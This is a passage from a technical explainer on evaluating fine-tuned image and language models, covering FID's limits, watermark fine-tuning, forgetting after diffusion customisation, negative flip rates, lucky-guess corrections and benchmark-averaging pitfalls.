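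PSNR and SSIM also moved in opposite directions in this experiment. Compared with the unmodified autoencoder, fine-tuning for reconstruction alone raised the final PSNR from 28.29 to 28.87 dB but lowered SSIM from 0.704 to 0.700. All of these numbers come from MRI scans, so we can't tell from them whether the autoencoder still handled ordinary photographs as before.

### Comparing whole sets of images

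PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare paired images. Where no pairs exist, researchers usually use the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) uses PSNR where an unwatermarked counterpart is available and FID to assess the quality and diversity of generated images.

To compute FID, a pretrained image classifier called Inception-v3 turns every image into 2,048 numbers, its features. The calculation then treats each set of features as a Gaussian distribution. With $\mu_r,\Sigma_r$ as the mean and covariance for the reference images and $\mu_g,\Sigma_g$ for the generated ones,

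$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero. FID can reveal that a generator has started to produce blurry images or has stopped producing some kinds of image, but it ignores which output belongs to which input. Shuffling the company's cleaned photographs so that every input was paired with a picture of the wrong box would sharply lower PSNR but leave FID unchanged.

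FID is a single number about two distributions and does not measure the quality of individual images, according to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026). The paper attributes apparent contradictions between earlier findings to the common interpretation of a lower FID as higher visual quality, which appears, for instance, in *Vision Foundation Models as Generalist Tokenizers for Image Generation* (2026). *FeaTok* (2026) adds that FID is sensitive to information about ImageNet's object categories, which Inception was trained on, so a developer can lower it substantially without improving the images. FID also often conflicts with human ratings.

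FID, where lower is better, can also rate generated images as better than real ones. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that the real photographs in ImageNet's validation set have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower, although their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. The researchers also fine-tuned generators to reduce FID directly and brought one down to 0.72. Models they fine-tuned on the features of newer networks looked better but had a worse FID. A developer who used a score as a training goal therefore can't also use it as independent evidence that quality held up.

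Yang and colleagues propose measuring the Fréchet distance from the training photographs to a generator's images, dividing it by the distance to real validation images, and averaging this ratio over six feature networks. A generator whose images are as close to the training photographs as the validation images are would score 1. Their fine-tuned generator scored 1.89.

FID also depends on the number of images. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about two million distinct entries, and estimating them from too few images raises FID even when both sets come from the same source. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) reports an FID of 2.31 between two sets of 10,000 real images, which is the noise floor for that kind of image and sample size. *HMARK* reports FIDs of 6.9 to 8.3 between images with and without its watermark, but such values are hard to judge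 without the corresponding FID between two unmarked sets.

### The universal-signature experiment

An experiment in *Securing Deep Generative Models with Universal Adversarial Signature* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows how much FID can miss. The experiment fine-tuned the generator itself to make generated images recognisable, so that users could not skip the step that adds a watermark.

They first trained two networks together. One network, $W$, added a faint pattern to a photograph, and the other, $F$, learned to tell photographs with the pattern from those without it. The training loss was

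$$\|W(x)-x\|^2+\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{cls}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the classifier's error and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The first term kept the pattern faint, and the second kept it detectable. On a collection of face photographs called FFHQ, the signed and unsigned pictures were 51.4 dB apart. That is a typical change of less than one step out of 255, yet $F$ sorted them with 100% accuracy.

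The researchers then fine-tuned existing generators on signed photographs without retraining $F$. The table gives the FID between 50,000 generated images and the training photographs before and after fine-tuning, and $F$'s accuracy in distinguishing the fine-tuned generator's images from real ones.

| Training photographs | Generator | FID before | FID after | Accuracy of $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
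| FFHQ | LDM | 9.70 | 9.20 | 100.0% |
| FFHQ | ADM | 12.32 | 13.61 | 100.0% |
| FFHQ | StyleGAN2 | 3.97 | 4.35 | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | LDM | 6.72 | 5.48 | 100.0% |
| ImageNet | ADM | 7.36 | 6.65 | 100.0% |

FID stayed similar after fine-tuning, and in three of the five cases it improved. Visual quality may well have been unharmed, but the generators had learned to put a detectable pattern into practically every image, which FID alone would not have revealed. FID uses only the mean and covariance of features that Inception uses to recognise objects, and those features need not reflect a pattern this faint.

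A second reason has to do with the reference. Zeng and colleagues compared each generator with the training photographs, and two generators can be equally far from those photographs in different directions. As *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* explains, FID is a squared distance between two Gaussians, so its square root obeys the triangle inequality. For the first row of the table, the FID between the old and new generators' own images could be anything from almost 0 to

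$$\left(\sqrt{9.70}+\sqrt{9.20}\right)^2\approx 38 .$$

A developer who wants to know whether a set of outputs has changed should therefore compute FID directly between the two models' outputs. Training a classifier to tell those outputs apart is a more sensitive test. High accuracy on images held out from training shows that the outputs differ, but not that the difference matters. Accuracy near 50% doesn't show that they are the same, because the classifier may have missed a real difference. Zeng and colleagues also trained an ordinary detector on two generators and tested it on a third. It scored between 49.8% and 51.6%, no better than guessing, even though a detector trained on the third generator could tell that its images were fake.

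### A fine-tuned image decoder

Developers often fine-tune only the decoder so that they can leave the model that supplies its latents unchanged. Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues did this in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) for generators that produce an image as a sequence of tokens. Each token stands for one vector in a fixed list, the codebook, and the decoder turns these vectors into pixels.

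The researchers wanted to hide a watermark in an image generator's choice of tokens. To detect it, the owner has to turn the image back into tokens, but with one generator only 66% of the tokens came back the same. The researchers fine-tuned the decoder, along with a copy of the encoder used only for detection, until the share was generally above 80%. They kept the original encoder and the codebook fixed because changing either could have altered what the generator's tokens represent.

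To preserve image quality they used a retention loss, a training term that penalises departure from the original model's outputs. With $D_0$ as the original decoder, $D$ as the fine-tuned one and $\hat z$ as the vectors for an image, it was

$$\|D(\hat z)-D_0(\hat z)\|^2+\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(D(\hat z),D_0(\hat z)\big).$$

Both terms measure how closely the output matches the original decoder's output. The researchers found that this comparison preserved quality well enough and made training easier than a comparison with the original photographs.

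The generator's FID over 50,000 images was 16.7 before fine-tuning and without a watermark. It was no higher with the fine-tuned decoder and the watermark. Adding another watermark, which helps the detector undo flips and rotations, raised it to 17.3. The images as a set were about as close to real photographs as before, but FID doesn't measure how much each image changed.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports both kinds of measurement for a latent diffusion model whose fine-tuned decoder watermarks every image. FID hardly changed on any task, but when the original and fine-tuned decoders worked from the same latents, the PSNR between their images averaged only about 30 dB, with an SSIM of about 0.9. The work argues that closeness to the original image matters less here because people see only the watermarked version, which just needs to be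 free of visible flaws. That is reasonable for images that people look at, but if the images go to a frozen classifier, the effect of a difference this large needs testing.

A decoder should be tested on latents from the generator as well as from the encoder. *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (2026) explains that the FID of reconstructed images tests the decoder only on latents that the encoder produces, while a generator may produce different ones. Reconstruction scores can therefore fail to predict the quality of generated images. In *Spectrum Matching* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the Stable Diffusion autoencoder to make its latents easier to generate. It reconstructed images slightly worse than the alternatives, but a diffusion model trained on its latents reached an FID of 1.66, compared with 1.98 for one trained on the original autoencoder's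 latents.

### Text-to-image models and matched seeds

A developer can give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts and seeds, then compare their images pair by pair. This is possible even for a prompt such as "a castle at dusk", which has no single correct image.

*Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization* (Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study customisation, in which a user teaches a model to draw a particular object or person. Tests of forgetting usually cover a fixed list of earlier tasks, but the researchers studied what they call open-world forgetting, which means losses anywhere in the range of things that a large pretrained model can draw. That range is too large to list, so they had to sample from it.

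They customised Stable Diffusion 1.5 to ten concepts (a lamp, a vase, two people, a cat, a dog, a lighthouse, a waterfall, a bike and a car), using about five images of each. They used two methods: DreamBooth, which attaches the new subject to a rarely used word, and Custom Diffusion, which adds a new word and changes only the part of the network that connects the prompt to the picture. Both methods also train on general images of the same kind of object, to stop the model from drawing the new lamp whenever somebody asks for a lamp.

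The researchers then took 10,000 prompts that real users had written, most of them unrelated to the ten concepts. They generated an image for each prompt with the original model and each customised model, using the same seed, and measured the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each customised model's image and the original model's image. If customisation had changed nothing, every similarity would have been 1.

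Images changed at least slightly for almost all prompts, and a long tail of them changed a great deal. The most similar pairs differed only in colours or small details, while some of the least similar differed in content, colours and composition, and the new image no longer matched the prompt. DreamBooth had similar effects on three newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 [dev] and Sana. Removing concepts from a model also had similar effects, as did storing its weights with fewer bits, which suggests that the problem is not limited to customisation.

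Low similarity for one pair of images does not prove that fine-tuning caused any forgetting. Image generation takes many steps, and a slight difference early on can lead to a different composition that fits the prompt equally well. Language models' answers similarly diverge after one changed token. To check whether a model had retained the concept of a vacuum cleaner, Laria and colleagues needed a test that did not depend on a whole generated image.

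### The diffusion model as a classifier

They used the diffusion model to classify real photographs. The method takes a labelled photograph $x$, mixes it with known noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t$, and has the model estimate the noise once for each candidate class $c_i$, with the class name as the prompt. A model that knows what a cat looks like should estimate the noise in a photograph of a cat better with "cat" as the prompt than with "dog". Averaging the errors over noise levels $t$ and noise samples gives a probability for each class:

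$$p_\theta(c_i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\{-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_i)\|^2\}}{\sum_j\exp\{-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_j)\|^2\}} .$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's noise estimate. The predicted class is the one with the smallest average error. This is zero-shot classification because the model isn't trained for the task. The researchers used the same noise for every model, so their inputs were identical. As with teacher forcing, each estimate starts from a given input, so errors can't accumulate.

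The test gives a capability metric that can be compared before and after customisation. The table shows average accuracy in percent over the ten customised models. The "worst class" columns give the drop in percentage points for the class whose accuracy fell most.

| Dataset | Images per class | Original | DreamBooth | Worst class | Custom Diffusion | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 81.6 | 75.9 | 32.4 | 80.0 | 17.0 |
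| STL10 | 50 | 93.0 | 91.3 | 18.6 | 91.4 | 12.2 |
| Pets | 14 | 86.9 | 82.6 | 36.4 | 83.5 | 33.6 |
| Food | 5 | 71.1 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 65.3 | 56.0 |
| Aircraft | 5 | 23.4 | 19.4 | 58.0 | 19.4 | 58.0 |
| ObjectNet | 5 | 28.5 | 25.3 | 56.0 | 25.8 | 58.0 |
| Flowers | 5 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 64.0 | 47.7 | 66.0 |

DreamBooth reduced average accuracy by more than 4 points on CIFAR10, Pets, Food and Aircraft. The worst-affected classes lost far more, with a drop of over 60 points on Flowers. Vacuum cleaners became microwaves, drills or laptops. The loss also depended on the concept. The ten DreamBooth models' accuracies on CIFAR10 had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, about as large as the average loss.

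### Why the worst class needs its own figure

An average over many classes can't show a loss concentrated in a few. Flowers has 102 classes of equal size in this test, so if the model went from recognising every image of one flower to none, average accuracy would fall by less than one point. A developer who allows a one-point drop would accept the new model, even though it would no longer work for users who need to recognise that flower. The averages for Flowers fell by only 3.4 and 2.4 points, while a single class lost 64 or 66.

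The largest of the many drops, 64 points, is also the figure most exposed to chance. To save computing time, Laria and colleagues cut each dataset to about 500 images, which left only five per class in four of the seven datasets, so each image counts for 20 points. The 64-point drop means that the ten models lost an average of 3.2 of the same five photographs, a small sample for one kind of flower.

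This could easily mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model got every image right before fine-tuning, and each image now has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A class of five images then has about a 0.9% chance of losing three or more, and the chance that at least one of 102 such classes does so is about 58%. The report would probably include a class whose accuracy had fallen by at least 60 percentage points, even though fine-tuning had affected every class equally.

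The results on CIFAR10 and STL10 are better evidence of uneven damage, even though the drops are smaller, because each class has 50 images. With DreamBooth, the worst class lost 32.4 points on CIFAR10 and 18.6 on STL10, while the averages fell by 5.7 and 1.7. A developer with a small test set should still report the worst class and its number of images, then retest that class on new images.

### Changes in colour and texture

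A customised model can still generate a recognisable car but change its make, colour and the street behind it. Laria and colleagues call this appearance drift, as opposed to semantic drift, in which one kind of thing turns into another. To measure appearance drift, they used the original model and every customised one to generate 1,000 images for each of 19 prompts, such as "beach", "chair" and an empty prompt.

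They compared the sets with three measures. The first was FID, with the original model's images in place of real photographs. The second was the kernel Inception distance (KID), which uses the same kind of features as FID but does not treat them as Gaussian. For the third, their own Color Drift Index, they plotted the colour of every pixel on a standard chart of visible colours and calculated how far one set's colours would have to move across the chart to match the other's.

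They also compared the original model with itself under different seeds, which gives a noise floor.

| | Color Drift Index | KID | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, other seeds | 0.11 | 0.01 | 31.3 |
| DreamBooth | 0.56 | 1.41 | 46.0 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.52 | 1.40 | 46.9 |

The first row shows that two-thirds of the FID of 46 appears even when the model is unchanged, so fine-tuning did less damage than the score alone would suggest. For the empty prompt, DreamBooth's FID of 62.0 was barely above the unchanged model's 59.5. KID is close to zero for the unchanged model, so its increase is much easier to interpret.

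DreamBooth models that the researchers had trained with a retention loss had an average FID of 29.1, which is below the floor. This would imply that their images were closer to the original model's images than two sets of the original model's images are to each other. Their KID was 0.27, well above its floor of 0.01. Shared seeds may explain the low FID. If each new image started from the same noise as one in the reference set, the two sets consisted of nearly identical pairs. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) warns that such pairing affects FID's bias in finite samples, and it reports a corrected value next to the raw one. The comparison with the original model should use the same arrangement of seeds as the floor, so that the two scores can be compared fairly.

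To check that their measures matched what people see, Laria and colleagues showed 24 participants an image from the original model alongside one from an ordinary customised model and one from a model trained with the retention loss. Participants chose the retention-loss model's image as more similar to the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Changes were larger for prompts close to the new concept. After the model was customised to one particular dog, its images of dogs in general varied less in breed and viewpoint. The background colour of the training photographs also shifted the colours of images unrelated to the new concept.

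## Measuring downstream task accuracy and changed answers

A slight shift in colour that makes no difference to a person looking at a picture may still lead a classifier to the wrong category. To find out whether a change matters for a task, a developer has to measure performance on that task. A language model can answer the test questions itself, while an autoencoder needs a downstream model that uses its output to answer them. Either way, the developer gets a list of answers from before fine-tuning and another from after, and can compare them item by item as well as in total.

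### Testing through a frozen downstream model

In the company's invented example, the same classifier, with the same resizing and scaling steps, categorizes the images from both autoencoders. Any changed categories beyond the noise floor therefore come from fine-tuning the autoencoder.

This test only works if the classifier stays frozen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fine-tuning makes the autoencoder turn reds slightly orange, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 94% to 85%. If the developer retrains the classifier on the new images, it learns to treat orange boxes as it once treated red ones, and accuracy may return to 94%. The test then shows no loss, although the autoencoder still turns reds orange and any other software that expects the old colours will still make errors.

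Retraining a downstream classifier can show whether the output still contains the information the task needs. If the retrained classifier regains its accuracy, the information is still there in an altered form. If it doesn't, fine-tuning has probably removed some of it. This test helps a developer who can retrain everything downstream, but the company can't do that.

Testing with a frozen classifier reveals only the changes that affect that classifier's decisions. A change that causes errors in one classifier may not affect another that was trained on badly lit photographs, so a developer whose images go to three systems should test all three.

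### Scoring a language model's own answers

When a language model answers the questions itself, the test code has to check whether each answer is right. Sheng and Lu (2026) used three common methods in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. For multiple-choice questions, they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. For mathematics, they let the model write out its reasoning and extracted the final answer. For programming tasks, they ran the model's code against a set of tests.

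Reading the option probabilities always yields an answer. With the other two methods, a model capable of answering correctly can still score zero because it writes the answer in an unexpected form or reaches the output length limit first.

### Flips and negative flips

A negative flip is an answer that changes from right to wrong. In the invented example, the answer flips on 280 of the 10,000 photographs, a flip rate of 2.8%, and 150 of these flips are negative.

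The negative flip rate is 1.5% if we divide the 150 by all 10,000 photographs, and 1.6% if we divide by the 9,400 that the original model got right. Echterhoff and colleagues divide by all inputs, while Sheng and Lu divide by those the old model got right. A report has to state which it uses, because the two rates can differ greatly when the original model was weak. Echterhoff and colleagues compared two versions of a small language model, Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 3.41% to 30.02%. Negative flips made up 2.01% of all questions, which is about 59% of the questions that Phi 1 had got right.

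The number of answers that changed from right to wrong, divided by the total number of inputs, shows how often users will meet a new error. If we divide instead by the number of inputs the original model answered correctly, we get the share of its right answers that users can no longer rely on.

The change in accuracy equals the wrong-to-right flips minus the right-to-wrong flips, both as shares of all inputs. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning, a Qwen model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 46.2% to 39.7%, and that 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong. About 2.6% must therefore have gone from wrong to right. The share of right-to-wrong flips can never be smaller than the net loss, whatever caused the loss. The fact that 9.1% exceeds the net loss of 6.5 points is therefore not evidence that the model forgot mathematical knowledge, although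 the paper treats it as support for that idea.

### Compressed models with the same accuracy and different answers

Echterhoff and colleagues trace the negative flip rate to 2021 work on image classifiers. Dutta and colleagues introduced flips as a measure for testing compressed language models in 2024. They applied six quantisation schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only the mildest scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, had a negligible flip rate.

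Harder tasks usually had more flips. With one 4-bit scheme, the flip rate was 3–6% on PIQA, an easy test of everyday physical reasoning, and 8–16% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. On GSM8K, which requires reasoning in several steps, the same scheme and its 8-bit version flipped 12–30% of answers.

The flips nearly cancel, even though a right answer to a four-option MMLU question has three ways to become wrong and a wrong answer has only one way to become right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's most probable option and its second, which they call the top margin. For the largest Llama 2 model, the average margin on MMLU was 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to change an answer with a narrow margin, and after 4-bit compression 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of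 the wrong ones.

That explains only part of the balance. Suppose the original model's accuracy was 60%. Out of every 100 answers, 3.0 right ones and 5.3 wrong ones would change. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, 57% of the changed wrong answers would have to become right, much more than the one in three expected if the remaining options were equally likely. Dutta and colleagues point out that they aren't equally likely, and that a model that narrowly missed the right answer may well have ranked it second. If accuracy is allowed to fall by one point, only 38% of the changed wrong answers need to become right.

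Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten, to test whether flips matter to users. The largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 7.43 to 7.06 with the 8-bit scheme and 7.02 with the 4-bit one, although its MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's. Some compressed versions of smaller models scored higher than their originals, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's grading. The same noise affects the largest model's scores, but all six schemes lowered them, so the decline is probably real. The researchers still describe flips as only a warning, because a changed benchmark answer may not lead to visible harm elsewhere.

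The same method works for fine-tuning, on inputs that fine-tuning was meant to leave alone, but the flip rates and the near balance between flips in each direction may not carry over. Compression changes a model without targeting any particular answer, and Dutta and colleagues found that its effect on token probabilities looked much like symmetric noise. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards new training data, so its flips can go mostly one way, as they did in *Synthesis by Design*.

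### Lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some flips are only guesses that came out differently. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, propose a correction for this. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a$, lucky guesses then make up $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all answers. With accuracy $a_0$ before training and $a_1$ after, they estimate the share of right-to-wrong flips due to chance as

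$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1),$$

and subtract it from the measured share. On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is 2% of all questions.

The formula assumes that a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer after it are independent events. But the questions a model can't answer before training are often the ones it can't answer afterwards, so the correction can be too small. For example, an unchanged model might always answer half the questions on a four-option test correctly and make a fresh random guess at the rest on each run. Between two runs, 9.4% of its answers would go from right to wrong, but the formula would subtract only 4.7 percentage points. If the model instead made the same guesses every time, no answers would change by chance and the correction would be too large. When a model samples its answers at random, as in this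 study, a second run of the original model measures the chance changes without assuming that these events are independent or that the guesses are fresh.

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with the models they were trained from, using 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Many mathematics answers went from wrong to right. The researchers argue that such gains don't make up for the losses, just as knowing about one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

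### Wrong answers that change

Echterhoff and colleagues studied a common arrangement in which a company trains a small adapter for each task on top of a base model. When a new base model comes out, the old adapters no longer fit, so the company trains new ones. Retraining the downstream part, instead of keeping it frozen, did keep accuracy up. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, accuracy was 72.74% with Llama 1 and 72.91% with Llama 2. Yet 10.27% of all answers went from right to wrong. Some answers would also have changed if the researchers had trained a second adapter on the same base model with a different seed, and this design needs the rate of those changes as its noise floor.

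To include changes from one wrong answer to another, the researchers' extended rate counts every input on which the new model is wrong and its answer differs from the old model's. If $M_0(x_i)$ and $M_1(x_i)$ are the two models' answers to input $x_i$ and $y_i$ is the right one, the rate over $N$ inputs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[M_1(x_i)\neq y_i \ \text{and}\ M_1(x_i)\neq M_0(x_i)\big],$$

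where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the invented example, both versions of the system misclassified 470 photographs. Suppose 60 of these moved to a different wrong category. The extended rate would be $(150+60)/10{,}000=2.1\%$, and the share of photographs whose category changed at all would be 3.4%. Dutta and colleagues found that counting wrong-to-wrong changes on multiple-choice tests raised their flip rates by roughly another 20–40%.

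### Free text

Free text such as a summary is seldom simply right or wrong, so Echterhoff and colleagues score each output against a reference text and count a regression when the new score is lower than the old one. They used ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with the reference. When the base model changed from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the average score for summaries of conversations rose slightly, from 32.06 to 32.28, but 48.96% of the summaries scored lower than before.

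That figure needs a comparison because it counts every drop, however small, and a summary can lose a point because the model chose a synonym. If an unchanged model wrote two sets of summaries with random sampling, nearly half of the summaries in the second set would also score lower than their counterparts in the first. The average size of the drops, which the researchers also calculate, is more informative. A developer could also count only drops larger than those between two runs of the original model.

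### Training against negative flips

The same study proposes a training method called MUSCLE, which takes the adapter for the new base model and trains it further on the task data. Training pulls the adapter's next-token probabilities towards those of the new task model where the adapter predicts the correct token, and towards those of the old task model where it doesn't. For the change from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.27% to 6.10% of all answers. Accuracy also rose by 6.6 points, so part of the reduction may come from the model making fewer errors overall.

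The method helped less when the new model was much stronger than the old one. From Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, negative flips on HellaSwag rose slightly, from 3.09% to 3.33%. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, the method lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3 points and barely reduced negative flips, probably because it was pulling the new model towards the old one, which got 97% of the problems wrong.

*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies preference training, which teaches a language model to write answers that people prefer. One common method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), rewards the model's answers according to scores from a separate reward model. Another, DPO (direct preference optimisation), trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Using three automated judges, the paper counts a negative flip whenever a judge rates the trained model's answer below the answer the same model gave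 before preference training.

FlipGuard adds a term to the training loss, but only when an answer seems to have got worse. In PPO, this is when the reward model scores the starting model's answer higher than the new one. In DPO, it is when the preferred answer has become less probable than it was under the starting model. The term makes the better answer more probable. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge rated worse than before on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

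| Training | Reward model | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37.7 | 25.8 | 26.5 |
| PPO with FlipGuard | 33.6 | 22.5 | 24.1 |
| DPO | 55.9 | 24.1 | 39.9 |
| DPO with FlipGuard | 46.7 | 20.6 | 31.9 |

All three judges found fewer negative flips with FlipGuard, but their counts differed, and they disagreed about whether ordinary DPO had helped. Llama 3 rated 37.6% of the DPO model's answers better than before and 24.1% worse, while GPT-4 rated 35.4% better and 39.9% worse. A negative flip rate for free text therefore depends heavily on the judge, so a developer should choose one judge before the test and use it throughout.

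### Predicting which answers will go wrong

Sheng and Lu tested whether developers can predict which inputs a new model will get wrong, so that they can send those inputs to the old model or to a person. They studied five updates within the same model family, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and one much larger step, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which they treated as a boundary case. The models in the five main pairs had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tests were two multiple-choice, two mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

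An update can cause many regressions while barely changing accuracy. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro fell by 0.6 points, but the new model gave wrong answers to 277 of the 951 questions the old model had answered correctly.

The researchers looked for signals that could pick out such cases. The simplest was the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compared the two models, for example by how much their probabilities for the same text differed. The researchers scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random negative flip above a random answer that stayed right. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They then checked whether adding a second signal to confidence improved the score on questions not used for fitting.

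Confidence alone did well on MMLU-Pro, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 across the five updates. It scored only 0.57 to 0.68 on the harder mathematics benchmark, and 0.42 to 0.80 on HumanEval, a programming test. Comparing the models' probabilities helped most often on programming tasks, but not reliably. On HumanEval, one such signal raised the score by 0.215 for the Gemma update and lowered it by 0.112 for the Mistral one. Each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips on that benchmark, so these differences could largely be chance. Even so, no signal was best across all tasks and updates, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

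Computing these scores also requires knowing which answers the old model got right. This isn't known in normal use, and without it the scores for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence also marks questions that both models get wrong, and sending those to the old model does not help.

Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model in three cases. In one update on GSM8K, confidence caught 40.0% of the negative flips, and the signal that compared the two models caught 26.7%. In the Gemma update on HumanEval, confidence caught none, and the comparison signal caught 5 of 17 (29.4%). Overall accuracy clearly improved only in that case, by 1.8 points. Sending inputs back has a limited benefit because the old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right. Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results, so a developer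 should expect worse results.

These were releases of new model versions, which may differ from each other more than a model does before and after narrow fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, the developer also knows what was in the training data, which can be a strong clue to which answers will change. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested whether a language model could give the identifiers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. Before fine-tuning, the model gave 43 of the tested identifiers correctly, and during fine-tuning it lost 24 of them. It lost identifiers for terms in the training set at about a tenth of the rate for terms left out of it. The exact ratio is uncertain with only 43 facts, but the direction of the difference is a reason to concentrate tests of spillover on what the training data did not cover.

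### Benchmarks near their ceiling

If the original and fine-tuned models both score 99%, at most 1% of answers can be negative flips. The questions may be so easy that a model could lose much of its ability and still answer them, so the choice of benchmark matters. In all five updates that Sheng and Lu studied, the new model lost a larger share of the old model's right answers on MATH than on the easier GSM8K. For the Llama update, the share was 20.0% on MATH and 8.1% on GSM8K.

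Benchmarks also stop being useful as models improve. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for building its test suite from existing benchmarks, so that new ones can be added. A developer with a saturated benchmark can replace it with harder questions or look for changes in the model's probabilities, which can shift long before an answer changes.

Very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem, because the original model knows few of the answers and so has little knowledge to lose. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, as Harmon and colleagues assume, the share of answers it knows is $(ka-1)/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of options and $a$ is its accuracy. In Sheng and Lu's test, Qwen 2.5 got 147 of 448 questions right on GPQA, a four-option science benchmark. By this formula, it knew only about 10% of the answers, and two-thirds of its right answers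 were lucky guesses. The next version got 61 of the 147 wrong, which is very weak evidence of lost knowledge.

### Answer format mistaken for lost ability

A fine-tuned model may still produce the right answer, but in a form that the test code can't parse. Harmon and colleagues found this when they examined models trained further on program code. When asked who was the president of the United States, such a model might answer and then continue with code that sometimes contained other answers, so it was hard to tell which one was the model's answer. Showing the model a few examples of the expected format reduced the problem.

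Thede and colleagues therefore measure format separately. They ask models to answer ordinary benchmark questions in a fixed structure and record how often a program can read the result. Suppose a model gives 980 readable answers to 1,000 questions before fine-tuning, of which 800 are right, and 850 readable answers afterwards, of which 700 are right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but among readable answers it goes from 81.6% to 82.4%. The drop therefore seems to come from formatting errors rather than lost knowledge.

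Somebody should check that conclusion by looking through a sample of the unreadable answers, because they may have come mostly from hard questions. If another program has to read the answers, the lost formatting is also a failure, and the developer should report it as one.

Answer length can cause a similar problem. Sheng and Lu left out answers that reached the maximum length, because a cut-off answer would have counted as wrong. This is reasonable for studying which answers regress, but fine-tuning can make a model more long-winded, and leaving out its longest answers would hide that change. The developer should report how many answers each model failed to finish.

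### Averages that hide a broken task

Zhu and colleagues also ran their models on six academic benchmarks. The table gives scores before preference training, after DPO, and after DPO with FlipGuard.

| Benchmark | Before | DPO | DPO with FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 74.15 | 76.27 | 78.80 |
| MMLU | 60.99 | 55.48 | 55.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.02 | 63.90 | 66.49 |
| HellaSwag | 62.47 | 72.71 | 73.74 |
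| GSM8K | 39.87 | 5.45 | 24.72 |
| Winogrande | 78.30 | 77.66 | 79.87 |
| Average | 60.47 | 58.58 | 63.20 |

DPO lowered the average by less than 2 points, but afterwards the model could hardly solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Gains on HellaSwag and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, made up for most of the loss. With FlipGuard, the GSM8K score was still 15 points lower than before training, but the average was higher, so a developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the model had improved.

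Fine-tuning may damage a task that none of the chosen benchmarks test. Thede and colleagues trained seven models on legal and medical material and used 28 benchmarks to measure changes in knowledge, default behaviour and the ability to follow instructions. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and by 0.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Its score for handling other languages fell by 16.4%, a drop that a law firm testing only in English would have missed. These percentages are relative to the original score, so a 16.4% fall would take a score of 80 to about 67.

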